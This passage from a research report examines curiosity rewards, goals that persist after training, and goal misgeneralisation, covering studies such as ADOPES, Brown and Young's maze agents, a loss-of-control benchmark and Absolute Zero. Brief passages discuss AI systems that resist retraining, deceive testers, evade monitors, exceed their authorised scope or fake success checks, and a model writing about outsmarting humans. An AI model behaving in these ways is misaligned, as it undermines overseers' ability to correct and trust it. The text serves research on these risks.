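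Because later rewards are discounted, cancelling a bonus of 1 near the start of a long episode requires a much larger penalty at the end. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and an episode of 640 steps, the longest in which PBIM had sped up learning, the penalty is about 600. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where episodes last up to 4,500 steps, it can reach around 10¹⁹. Forbes and colleagues found that PBIM agents almost immediately learned to stand still and never scored a point.

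GRM worked best when it cancelled each bonus on the next step, but it still did worse than RND. Forbes and colleagues therefore developed ADOPS, a method that doesn't require the bonuses to cancel. It changes a bonus only if the bonus would alter which actions look worthwhile for the task. It checks this using the agent's separate estimates of future task reward and future intrinsic reward.

Suppose that the current policy expects a task return of 5 and an intrinsic return of 2 from some state, for a total of 7. One action would lower the expected task return to 4, but it brings a bonus of 1 and leads to a state with a discounted intrinsic return of 2.7. The total is then 7.7, so the action looks better than the current policy even though it is worse for the task. ADOPS cuts the bonus from 1 to just under 0.3, which brings the total just below 7. If the total had already been below 7, ADOPS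 would not have changed the bonus. When an action is good for the task but the intrinsic reward makes it look bad, ADOPS raises the bonus instead.

These estimates are unreliable early in training, so one version, ADOPES, starts with the unaltered bonus and phases in the corrections. The table compares the methods with RND on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

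| Method | Treatment of the bonus | Task reward compared with RND | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBIM | Takes it all back at the end | None earned | 1 for each of two versions |
| GRM | Takes it back one step later | Lower (p = 0.009 and 0.031) | 10 for each of two versions |
| PIES | Fades to zero by halfway | Lower (p = 0.059) | 20 |
| ADOPES | Gradually corrects it | Higher (p = 0.038) | 20 |

ADOPES is the most promising of these methods, but the evidence comes from one game. Forbes and colleagues tested three versions, so its advantage over RND could plausibly be due to chance. Their proof that ADOPS preserves the best policy assumes accurate value estimates and a learning algorithm that never settles on a policy that a small change would clearly improve. The first assumption fails when an agent has never found the treasure in a room, because it can't accurately estimate what the room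 is worth.

All of these remedies protect the task reward as the designer wrote it. They would not have helped the bird in the corridors, which got stuck because it followed the task reward with a bad model. They also would not have stopped Motif's agents from eating the yellow mold, because the trick earned the task reward. Klissarov and colleagues dealt with that by changing the check to accept the oracle only if the player wasn't hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards could still complete the task, but less often.

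## Whether a curiosity drive outlasts training, and whether it would do harm

A designer can fade out a curiosity bonus, but the policy may keep some of what it learned from the bonus. Some researchers worry that a capable AI system could develop a lasting drive to investigate things even when doing so harms people.

The worry that a curiosity drive could outlast training and do harm rests on four claims: training rewards curiosity; the policy comes to seek novelty for its own sake, not just the particular rooms that were new during training; this tendency survives later training on other rewards; and the agent becomes capable enough for the tendency to conflict seriously with what people want. Many agents already receive curiosity rewards, but the other three claims are much less certain. Some useful evidence on the third comes from agents trained to find coloured shapes.

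### Goals left over from earlier training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young generated a new eight-by-eight maze for every attempt and put one of twelve objects in it. The object was a cross, diamond, plus or ring, coloured black, red or blue. The agent saw the maze as an image, received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each move that didn't reach it.

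They trained one agent on each object for three million steps. They then copied each agent eight times and trained each copy for another three million steps on a different red or black object. This gave them 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

Each test maze contained two objects. Adding green and two new shapes brought the total to 24 objects, which made 276 possible pairs. Each agent made 100 attempts with each pair, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

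Nothing in training required the agents to choose consistently between objects. To find out whether they did, Brown and Young gave each object a score, V, much as chess players have ratings. If an agent reaches one of two objects, the probability that it is A rather than B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If A scores 100 more than B, and B scores 100 more than C, the agent should choose A over B 64% of the time and A over C 76% of the time. Brown and Young fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of its pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores identified the object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. This is an average over 298 agents, including another 190 that they trained with an unrewarded object in some of the mazes. It shows that an agent's choices were consistent with each other, but not how well anyone could predict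 them from the agent's training.

The researchers then averaged the scores of all the objects with a given feature, such as all the red ones. After the second stage, the 96 agents still valued features of their first goal, even those that the second goal didn't have. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more than if it had appeared only in the second stage, and valued the second goal's new feature much less. Reversing the two stages could therefore change what an agent preferred at the end.

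The preferences an agent acquired in a stage also depended on which features its network learned most easily. The agent trained only on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the one trained only on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Black, also the colour of the maze walls, mattered least.

### Why an old preference can survive

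Brown and Young explain these results with a model they call latent policy gradients. It follows ten numbers through a simulation of training, compared with 4.8 million parameters in each agent's network. In a simplified version, every feature has a value, and an object's value, v, is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. The probability that the agent goes to the object when there is nothing else in the maze is

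P = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

Simulated training raises the values of the goal's features until v reaches a fixed level, which is about 1.4 in the fitted model and corresponds to a probability of about 80%. Suppose all features start at 0 and are equally easy to learn. The values after training are then:

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring | Red cross | Red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
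| Red ring only | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 1.75 | 1.4 |

At the start of the second stage, the red ring is already worth 0.7 because it is red. Training adds only another 0.7, which it divides between red and ring. Red therefore ends up with more value than either stage alone would give it, and ring gets half the value it would have had without the first stage. The value of cross doesn't change, so this simplified agent ends up preferring the red cross to the red ring, which it trained on last. The full model allows for features that are harder to learn or that the network confuses with each other, so it doesn't always predict this preference.

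The cross keeps its value because there are no crosses in the second stage. Liking crosses never reduces the agent's reward, so training doesn't weaken the preference. When an unrewarded object is present, the model lowers the value of that object's features, which makes the agent more likely to choose the goal.

Brown and Young compared this model with simpler ones. The table shows the average difference between the predicted and actual probabilities, measured by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. For the last column, they fitted each model only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict the choices of agents with two.

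| Model | All 298 agents | Two-stage agents, predicted from one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Same, but ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Same, but using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Using only the last stage makes the predictions much worse, so the first stage still matters. The order of the stages matters less. When the researchers excluded attempts that reached neither object, the full model correctly predicted the preferred object from training history 79% of the time, compared with 72% for the model that used only the last stage.

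These results come from one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once. They also mention that much longer training might weaken the influence of earlier goals.

### Why novelty may behave differently

The first-stage goals in this experiment were objects. None of the agents received a reward for novelty, so the results don't show that a curiosity drive would outlast training.

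Unlike a red cross, which looks the same in every maze, an object's novelty depends on what the agent has already seen. A policy that acts on the current image alone, like those of Brown and Young, has no record of where it has been. It can learn to seek features that often accompany novelty, such as doors or moving objects, but after training it can't tell a door it has used a hundred times from one it has never opened. A policy with a memory could learn to go to whatever it hasn't seen before.

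Later training is also more likely to expose a general taste for novelty than a taste for a particular object. An agent that likes crosses loses no reward in a maze without them, but unfamiliar things are much more common, and each move spent on a detour to look at one would reduce the agent's reward by 0.1. If novelty works like an unrewarded object in Brown and Young's model, later training should reduce the agent's interest in it wherever that interest delays the task. The interest would be most likely to survive if later training took place in narrow, familiar surroundings, and it could then reappear when the agent moved somewhere less familiar.

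Many curiosity rewards fade as the world becomes familiar, which is one reason for optimism. Training first rewards the agent for going to each new thing and then stops, so the agent has little reason to stay attached to any of them. There is also some evidence that exploration doesn't always continue without its reward. When Forbes and colleagues phased out the bonus in *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent's score fell and never recovered. But a lower score doesn't show that the agent lost its attraction to novelty, because an agent can still be drawn to novelty while playing badly.

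However, a tendency can outlast the reward that produced it. In the second stage, Brown and Young's agents got no reward for their first object unless it was also the second goal, yet they still valued its features afterwards. Some bonuses also never fade completely. The episodic part of Never Give Up's bonus resets with every game, so an agent can be rewarded thousands of times for following the same general rule. The fading of a reward is therefore a better argument against a lasting attachment to particular things than against a lasting interest in whatever is new.

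To test directly whether a curiosity drive outlasts training, researchers could train two groups of agents with memory, one on a task reward plus a curiosity bonus and the other on the task reward alone. They would then train both groups on the task reward alone until they were equally good at the task. In the test, each agent would pass an object it had never seen and one it knew well, neither useful for the task. Different agents would have to be familiar with different objects, because otherwise a preference for bright colours could look like curiosity. If the first group made more detours to unfamiliar objects, the bonus would have left a lasting effect. Lengthening the final stage of training would then show how long the effect lasted, and varying how much reward agents lost by making detours in that stage would show whether that loss is what removes it.

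Designs with a separate exploration policy, such as Plan2Explore, largely avoid the problem, although the task policy could still learn habits from its own reward.

### Curiosity as a means and as an end

An agent can look for information because it expects to use it, as a mechanic might read a dull manual to repair an engine. An agent with a curiosity drive would look for information even if it had no use for it.

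Steven Byrnes studies the safety of hypothetical AI systems that learn in a similar way to the brain. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, which he last revised in January 2026, he argues that such a system may need a curiosity reward to become powerful, but might then satisfy its curiosity at the expense of things people care about much more. In his extreme example, a system is so curious about patterns in the digits of π that it wipes out humanity and covers the Earth with computers to calculate more digits.

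Byrnes treats this as what this report calls reward misspecification, because the designers would be rewarding something other than what they ultimately want. He is more hopeful about it than about other parts of the problem. He argues that once a system is intelligent enough, designers can probably turn off the curiosity reward without harming the system's abilities, and that doing so should eventually improve them.

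A capable agent may not need a separate curiosity drive, because it can work out for itself when information is worth having. AlphaZero, a chess program, learned to protect its queen without a separate reward for doing so. An agent that isn't curious might miss details that turn out to matter, such as a fire hose it had no reason to look for until a fire started. But if this happened often, a sufficiently capable agent could notice and look around more.

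Choosing when to turn the reward off is harder. Byrnes expects that designers might have to find the right moment by trial and error, using systems that could be trying to deceive them or escape from their tests. He says he doesn't have a great answer. He also points out that agents with many different goals have a reason to stop anyone from changing those goals. A system that already valued learning for its own sake might therefore resist training meant to remove that goal. Brown and Young's results suggest that an old goal may persist even if the agent does nothing to protect it.

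Training might produce a curiosity drive even without a curiosity reward. Finding things out helps with many tasks, so an agent trained on a variety of them will often receive reward after investigating something. It may learn to investigate only when this is useful, or it may come to value investigation itself. The same could happen with other generally useful activities, such as stockpiling resources or gaining access to more tools.

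In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo describes how an agent's narrow values could become broad ones. The agent comes to represent its earlier values as examples of a simpler and more general value. For instance, an agent that values exploring rooms, reading files and testing programs might come to value understanding things in general. Ngo considers this the most plausible way for a highly capable AI to acquire broad, misaligned goals that would give it a reason to take over.

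This is a hypothesis about future systems. Exploring rooms, reading files and testing programs are also examples of doing an assigned task well, so the same process could lead to the goal the designer intended. Some trained agents have no single general goal. The network that Mini and colleagues studied went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others, depending on the distances. That network was small and had learned only one game, so it is weak evidence about systems that can reflect on their own goals.

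### Whether a curious AI would protect people

Elon Musk has argued that curiosity would make AI safer. When he presented his company xAI in 2023, he proposed building a "maximally curious" AI that tries to understand the universe. He expected it to favour humanity because a world with people is more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. Schmidhuber has similarly argued in interviews that curious machines would be fascinated by life and by the civilisation that created them, and would want to protect both, at least until the machines understood them.

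The argument is strongest if the agent is patient. Suppose it can learn 1 unit a year by watching people for the next hundred years, or 30 units immediately through an experiment that destroys the society it is studying. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, watching is worth about 63 units, so the agent leaves people alone. With γ at 0.9, watching is worth only about 10 units, so it runs the experiment. Even the patient agent has no reason to protect anyone after the hundred years.

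Scott Alexander replied to Musk in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He likes the idea of avoiding one group's morality, but points out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human happiness, or make half of humanity suffer to compare the two halves. It might learn more quickly by scanning people and running simulations than by leaving society intact. Once it had learned enough about happy people, it would probably study something else.

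If an agent's interest in something fades with familiarity, its curiosity is less likely to become a permanent problem. But this also makes curiosity less reassuring, because it is less likely to keep protecting people.

Alexander also doubts that anyone could train an AI to have the right kind of curiosity. Suppose a company rewards a system for behaviour that looks curious, and the system explores lost cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It may have learned to maximise its knowledge of the position of every atom in the solar system. It could achieve this by destroying the solar system, which would leave nothing to be uncertain about. This would be goal misgeneralisation, with curiosity as the intended objective.

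He suspects that, for most formal definitions of curiosity, something dull also satisfies the definition better than people do. The noisy TV and the display in the alarm environment are simple examples.

Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, because its owner could tell it to be curious and later tell it to stop. He objects to relying on the goal of understanding the universe to make an AI safe, but not to the goal itself. His scenarios are thought experiments, and he calls them "a bit overdramatic". They show that an AI's interest in people doesn't guarantee their welfare, but not how likely a curious AI is to do harm.

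### Agents that seek only knowledge

Laurent Orseau, one of Langosco's co-authors on goal misgeneralisation, has studied idealised agents whose only goal is knowledge. In 2011, he and Mark Ring considered what different ideal agents would do with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its observations with any it chooses. An agent that maximises a reward signal would use the box to show itself the highest possible reward. A knowledge-seeking agent would have no such reason to use it, because it would already know what it would see.

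The formula for information gain gives the same result. If the agent chooses an observation itself, it learns nothing about the outside world, so its uncertainty does not change and its reward is zero. Orseau's first version of the agent was designed for predictable worlds and could have been attracted to noise in a world with randomness. In 2013, Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter addressed this with a version based on information gain.

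This is an advantage of rewarding knowledge, because the agent can't satisfy itself with an illusion. But it also keeps the agent's attention on the real world, including people, and the reward doesn't limit how the agent investigates them. These ideal agents also need more computation than any real computer could provide, so we can't predict from the results how a trained network would behave.

### Curiosity in current language models

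*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes curiosity in a set of tests for language models and defines it as a drive to explore beyond the assigned task or authorised scope. It is one of the paper's five "misaligned motives", along with self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, and seeking approval even at the expense of truth or safety.

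The framework also measures whether a model has dangerous capabilities and whether it can avoid detection by a monitor. It covers 13 aspects of behaviour with 29 tasks. Huang and colleagues multiply the scores for motive, capability and evasion to get an overall score. A model that scored 0.5 on each would score 0.125 overall, and a model that scored zero on evasion would score zero overall, however curious it was.

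To test whether the score predicts failures, the researchers ran 13 models through 400 simulated cases in which a model could pursue a harmful objective. They counted a failure only if the model achieved the objective and a monitor, GPT-4.1, didn't detect it. Models with higher overall scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84. When they compared scores and failures separately for each model in each of 20 scenarios, the correlation was 0.57.

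These correlations are for combined scores, so they don't show that curiosity causes failures. Some scenarios also pushed models towards the harmful objective. In one, the model's instructions were to save a copy of some malicious code in a hidden folder before deleting the original. A model that did this may simply have been following instructions.

This definition of curiosity also differs from the one used for the Atari agents. It excludes investigation within the assigned task, however wide, and might include a model that goes outside its task because it has misunderstood its instructions or is trying too hard to be thorough. The measure can help a company check whether a model stays within its limits, but it doesn't identify why a model goes outside them. A model could do badly on it without ever having received a curiosity reward.

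Two other observations also leave open whether a curiosity drive outlasts training. Cloos and colleagues' island agents pursued a similar range of activities with or without a file telling them they were curious, but none had a measured curiosity reward in training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in one security test seemed mainly interested in how the test's scoring worked, but this doesn't show that training had given them a general drive to investigate.

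To find the cause, a developer could train two copies of the same model, one with an exploration bonus and one without, and then give both the same further training. The developer would place harmless files outside the assigned task and tell both copies to leave them alone. If the copy trained with the bonus opened more of these files, even when they could not help with the task, this would be direct evidence that rewarding exploration can lead a language model to exceed its authority.

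## Goal misgeneralisation in agents that choose their own goals

In CoinRun, the designers wanted the agent to reach the coin, so running past it was a mistake. Mistakes are harder to define when an agent sets its own goals. For example, nobody asked the agents on the simulated island to build towers, so never building one was not a mistake.

Suppose a company buys a robot to handle boxes in a warehouse. The robot first spends a month in a training hall, where it sets itself goals such as "take the box in bay 3 to the trolley" and gets a reward when its camera shows that it has succeeded. Every attempt in the hall starts with all the boxes on the top shelf, but the warehouse has boxes on every shelf.

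### Two standards for judging a self-chosen goal

The definition of goal misgeneralisation assumes that there is an intended objective, because it refers to an "unintended" goal or a "correct" training reward. The formula of Langosco and colleagues does not state this assumption, and needs only a reward function and a new environment in which the reward is low. But the robot's reward function changes with every goal it sets, so someone still has to decide which one to use.

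The intended objective could be the goal the robot set itself. This standard is easy to apply because the robot records its goals. The goal must be the one recorded before the attempt, since hindsight relabelling can turn any result into a success. But by this standard, a robot that decides to stack boxes against a fire door and succeeds has done nothing wrong.

The other candidate is the purpose people built the robot for, such as getting customers' boxes to the loading door without hurting anyone. By this standard, blocking the fire door is clearly wrong, but the standard is hard to apply to the robot's practice. Dropping an empty box delivers nothing, but it may teach the robot how boxes fall. During practice, the robot also got the same reward for achieving any goal, whether or not the goal had anything to do with deliveries. Judged by the company's purpose, that reward was wrong from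 the start, so much of the robot's useless behaviour is due to reward misspecification rather than goal misgeneralisation.

One standard is whether the robot did what it set out to do, and the other is whether that was worth doing. A robot can meet either standard and fail the other.

### Four ways for the robot to fail

Each part of the autotelic loop can go wrong while the others work as planned:

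| Faulty part | Goal | What happens | Robot's own record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal generator | Stack ten boxes against the east wall | The stack blocks a fire door | Success |
| Goal selector | Turn a box by another five degrees | The robot gets better at turning boxes but hardly practises deliveries | Success |
| Success check | Put a box on the trolley | The robot holds the box between the camera and the trolley | Success |
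| Policy | Take the box from the bottom shelf of bay 3 | The robot reaches for the top shelf of bay 3 | Failure |

The robot's own success rate would reveal only the fault in the policy.

**The generator** proposes goals that are useless or harmful. If the robot was rewarded during practice for achieving any goal, including stacking boxes against walls, the fault is reward misspecification. But suppose people rated the proposals during practice and correctly approved of stacking boxes against walls, because the hall had no doors there. If the generator later proposes stacking boxes in front of a fire door, it has misgeneralised. To detect this, the company could give the generator descriptions of unfamiliar warehouses and have people read its proposals before the robot acts on any of them.

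A goal generator can also interfere with goals that people assign. Nachkov and colleagues let their language-model agent refine, modify or replace the user's task. They suggest that the agent may have chosen poorly because the underlying model had probably never been trained to generate tasks.

The selector favours easy progress. A robot that selects goals by learning progress could spend nearly all its practice turning boxes by slightly different angles because it improves more slowly at deliveries, like the agent that kept collecting different amounts of wood. When the selector is a fixed formula, this is misspecification, because the robot is doing exactly what the formula favours. A learned selector could misgeneralise, for example by continuing to choose light boxes because those offered the most progress in the hall. This would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary error in predicting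 progress.

The company could detect the problem by testing the robot on useful tasks it did not know about while practising. In open-ended learning, as *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) describes it, a robot first explores without assigned tasks and is then scored on its average reward over tasks that people assign. If the robot keeps reporting progress while this score stays flat, it is probably practising the wrong things.

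**The success check** accepts a false success. From the camera's position, a box held in front of the trolley looks like a box on the trolley. If this happens during practice, the robot gets a reward for holding the box there and learns to do it, which is reward misspecification. If the check worked in the hall and fails only in the warehouse's dimmer light, the check has generalised badly, but the policy may still be trying to load the trolley. Scales under the trolley would expose the error. People should also inspect a sample of the recorded successes, because inspecting only the failures would miss it. An undetected false success may stay in the robot's memory and mislead its later choices, as some of the island agents' notes did.

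In the clearest case of goal misgeneralisation, the policy sends the robot to the top shelf whatever its goal is. The robot drives to the right bay, avoids the forklifts and raises its arm smoothly, but reaches for the wrong shelf. The practice reward was correct for every goal the robot attempted. The robot fails at its own goal, and at the company's purpose too if a customer is waiting for that box. The stricter definition of Shah and colleagues also requires that the robot be able to fetch the box, so the company should check that the robot's camera can see the bottom shelf and its arm can reach it.

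An average success rate could hide this fault. If 90% of the boxes the robot must fetch are on the top shelf, it could succeed 90% of the time while ignoring the shelf named in the goal. A better test is to put one box on the top shelf of bay 3 and another on the bottom shelf, then change only the goal. If the robot reaches up both times, the goal has no effect on which shelf it chooses.

Self-chosen goals could help here because the robot can move boxes and so create its own distinguishing situations. Exploring a CoinRun level could not help in this way, because the agent cannot move the coin. Suppose the robot sets itself the goal of putting the box from bay 3 on the bottom shelf, and nobody puts the box back. The next time it tries to fetch that box, it fails. Repeated failures would lower its success rate on a goal it had mastered, and a selector based on absolute learning progress would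 give that goal more practice. The robot would still need to reach down occasionally to discover what works, and none of this would happen if someone tidied the hall after each attempt. This is an inference from how the parts work. An experiment could test it by leaving the boxes where the robots put them in one group and resetting them in another.

### The purpose framework

Baldassarre and colleagues use the term "autonomy-alignment problem" for the wider difficulty of getting a robot to do what people want and avoid what they don't, while still letting it discover useful goals and skills that nobody thought to request. They compare this to the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, except that the robot chooses between objectives rather than actions. They focus on open-ended robots because these are the most likely to learn things that people don't want.

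Their framework has three levels. At the human level, a purpose is something people want regardless of where the robot works, such as "ordered boxes are at the loading door", and a goal is the version of that purpose for a particular place. At the robot level, the robot likewise has its own purposes and goals. A purpose that designers build into the robot, such as keeping its battery charged, is called a need, and one that the robot learns, usually from people, is called a mission. The third level is the domain, which is the robot's body and its surroundings. The states of the domain that satisfy a goal are called state-goals.

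In simplified notation, a purpose is a set of outcomes:

P = {e : U(e) ≠ 0}

Here e is a description that could apply in any warehouse, such as the number of ordered boxes at the door, and U(e) is its utility, or how desirable it is. A negative utility marks an outcome to avoid. In a particular warehouse, the robot's goal is then

G = {o : f(o) ∈ P}

where o is something the robot could observe and f translates it into the terms of the purpose. A person standing in the same warehouse has a corresponding goal based on what they can see. "Triangular alignment" holds when the human's purpose and goal and the robot's purpose and goal all lead to the same states of the world.

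This lets us describe the top-shelf problem more precisely when it arises in the robot's purpose instead of its policy. Suppose the robot has learned the mission "clear the top shelf", while people want it to bring them the boxes they ordered. If every practice order was for all the boxes in the hall, the same states satisfied both the mission and what people wanted, so the robot was aligned there. In the warehouse, different states satisfy the two. Alignment has to hold in every domain where the robot might work, but people can check it only in those they have tried.

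Baldassarre and colleagues divide the problem into four parts:

1. Human-robot alignment: the robot's purposes must match people's purposes.
2. Purpose arbitration: the robot must decide what comes first, for example when a delivery is due and its battery is low.
3. Purpose-goal grounding: the robot must work out which arrangement of the actual boxes would satisfy a purpose.
4. Competence acquisition: the robot must learn the skills to bring that arrangement about.

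The division is useful because the remedies differ. Training a robot to move its arm better won't help if it has misunderstood what people want. But the framework doesn't distinguish a lack of skill from skill applied to the wrong goal. It measures competence by, for instance, the probability that the robot achieves a goal within a certain time. A robot that can't move its arm and one that skilfully reaches for the wrong shelf both score zero on bottom-shelf goals, although only the second shows goal misgeneralisation.

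The result also depends on how much people want from the robot. In one version of the alignment problem, they only need the robot to reliably achieve one state that fulfils the purpose. In another, they want it to achieve as many of these states as possible, and its score is its average competence across them. If half of the relevant goals involve the top shelf, and the robot always succeeds at those and never at the rest, it scores 1 in the first version and 0.5 in the second. A company that tests only whether the robot can deliver a box would therefore miss its failure on the other goals.

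### Correcting a purpose after seeing the behaviour

In a hypothetical use of the framework, a user gives a household robot the purpose of visiting people during the day. The robot also visits them at night, because nothing in the purpose discourages this. The user then adds a utility of −10 for night visits and +1 for recharging at night, so doing both in the same night gives a total of −9.

Such corrections are practical when mistakes are easy to see and do little harm, but the company can't wait for a fire to find out that it should have told the robot to keep the fire door clear. A penalty may also be too small. If each delivery is worth 1 and the penalty for blocking the door is 10, a robot that adds up utilities will block the door whenever this allows at least eleven more deliveries. Baldassarre and colleagues describe an alternative in which the robot has to satisfy its most important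 purposes before the others can influence it. This keeps the door clear, but a robot that always puts safety first might stay still whenever there is any chance of an accident.

The hardest step is giving the robot its purpose. Designers can build it in, but only if they know it in advance. The robot can infer it from examples, but examples from the training hall would fit both "bring the ordered boxes" and "clear the top shelf". People can state it in ordinary language, which lets the human and robot purposes take the same form. But Baldassarre and colleagues point out that language is ambiguous, so the same sentence can mean different things to a person and a robot. The framework does not specify which of these methods to use.

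The framework leaves open how to measure the overlap between what people want and what the robot pursues. Its formal version covers only end states, so it leaves out goals such as keeping an aisle clear all day. The scenarios are hypothetical, so the framework's value for designing robots is still mostly untested.

### Absolute Zero: a model trained to invent its own tasks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained each language model both to invent tasks and to solve them. Each task involves a short program, an input and the resulting output. The model sees part of this and has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples. Running the code shows whether the answer is right, so nobody has to write questions or answers.

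To reward the proposer, the system has the solver attempt a task several times and calculates its success rate, p:

r_propose = 0 if p is 0 or 1, and 1 − p otherwise

The proposer receives a reward of 0.5 if the solver succeeds in four of eight attempts, 0.875 if it succeeds in one, and 0 if it always or never succeeds. Zhao and colleagues say that this favours tasks of moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver almost never solves.

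The reward is meant to measure how much the solver would learn, but a low success rate can have other causes. Suppose a program scrambles a number so thoroughly that the solver can only guess the last digit of the result. The solver will be right about 10% of the time, and the proposer will earn about 0.9 for a task that teaches the solver nothing. This is another example of the noisy TV problem. If a warehouse robot's goal generator had the same reward, it might keep proposing throws that land on the trolley one time in ten by luck.

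In the best-known result, the average score of a seven-billion-parameter coding model on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of that size in the comparison, trained on 57,000 human-selected problems, scored 48.6. The mathematics score alone rose by 15.2 points, although the model had trained only on code. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points at three billion parameters to 13.2 at fourteen billion. With Llama 3.1, a weaker starting model, the gain was 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from training on human-selected problems.

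The "zero" in the name refers to the data for this stage of training. The models had already learned from large amounts of human writing and code, and the researchers defined the three types of task. To find out what each part of the method contributed, they removed parts of it in turn, using a general-purpose model of the same size:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 39.8 |
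| Only tasks that ask for the output | 43.3 |
| Proposer doesn't see earlier tasks | 43.8 |
| Proposer gets no training | 45.4 |
| Full method | 46.8 |

Training the proposer accounts for only 1.4 of the 7 points gained. The model could already invent useful tasks when prompted, and most of the improvement came from practising on them. The results are therefore good evidence that a model can learn from tasks it sets itself, but weaker evidence that it needs a reward for choosing them.

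### The "uh-oh moment"

Zhao and colleagues also reported that the version based on Llama 3.1 sometimes produced worrying text while reasoning. In the example they quote, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They called this the "uh-oh moment" and concluded that such systems still need oversight even if people no longer have to supply the tasks.

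The statement was worth reporting, but one quotation doesn't show that the model had acquired a goal of defeating people. The paper mentions several instances but gives no rate in its main text. If the model wrote the sentence while inventing a puzzle, "outsmart" may just have meant making the puzzle difficult, which the proposer's reward encourages. Language models also sometimes write strange things without being trained on self-chosen tasks. To test whether this training was responsible, researchers could compare how often the model makes similar statements before training, after training on its own tasks and after training on tasks written by people. They would also need to check whether the statements predict anything the model does.

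### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is to **restrict the goals**. The company could allow the robot to set only goals of the form "take the box from bay X to the trolley". The robot would then never decide to build a wall of boxes, but it would also never discover that it can slide heavy boxes instead of lifting them. With a fixed list of bays, it would eventually run out of new goals and so would no longer be open-ended. The restriction could also make the top-shelf problem worse, since the robot could no longer put a box on the bottom shelf and discover its mistake.

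Absolute Zero gives a rough idea of how much restricting an agent's goals can reduce its learning. The model's average score rose by 7 points when it could set itself all three types of task, but by only 3.5 when it could set itself just one. Narrowing the range of goals can therefore halve what an agent gains from practice, although these scores measure learning on a set of tests, not open-endedness.

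**A person or a model could also judge each goal**. A person would probably notice the fire door, but if the robot proposes 1,000 goals a day and each takes 30 seconds to judge, judging them all takes more than eight hours. A language model, as used in OMNI, is faster but may share the generator's blind spots. Either judge is also likely to reject goals whose value isn't obvious yet, such as dropping empty boxes, which would keep the robot's discoveries close to what the judge already understands. The system also has to store the judgements for them to have a lasting effect, which users' advice to Nachkov and colleagues' agent did not have.

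The robot could also **check a goal before acting on it**. It might reject goals that it can't reach, as Zhao's evaluator does for planners, or simulate the result and look for blocked doors. Absolute Zero runs every proposed program before using it as a task. It rejects programs that fail to run, use certain risky software packages or give different outputs when run twice. Two runs don't catch every random program, because one that tosses a fair coin gives the same output twice half the time. The rule against randomness also excludes a large class of programs that Zhao and colleagues would like to include in future versions.

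Checking goals in advance works best when the robot's world model is accurate. But a curious robot has the most to learn from goals whose results its model can't yet predict, and a cautious check will reject many of these. The company could let the robot try uncertain goals in a hall with empty boxes and no people. This would preserve more of the robot's freedom to choose goals, but the hall would have to resemble the warehouse in the relevant ways.

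None of these remedies would catch the fault in the policy. "Take the box from the bottom shelf of bay 3" is an allowed goal that any judge would approve and any safety check would pass, but the robot would still reach for the top shelf. The company has to test both the goal and what the robot does with it. One test isn't enough if the robot keeps learning. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *What If AI Never Stops Learning?*, which describes a paper by Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues, calls for ways to assess risks that emerge over long periods of autonomous exploration and to monitor whether systems stay aligned as they change. For this robot, that would include repeating the test with boxes on different shelves after each new period of practice.
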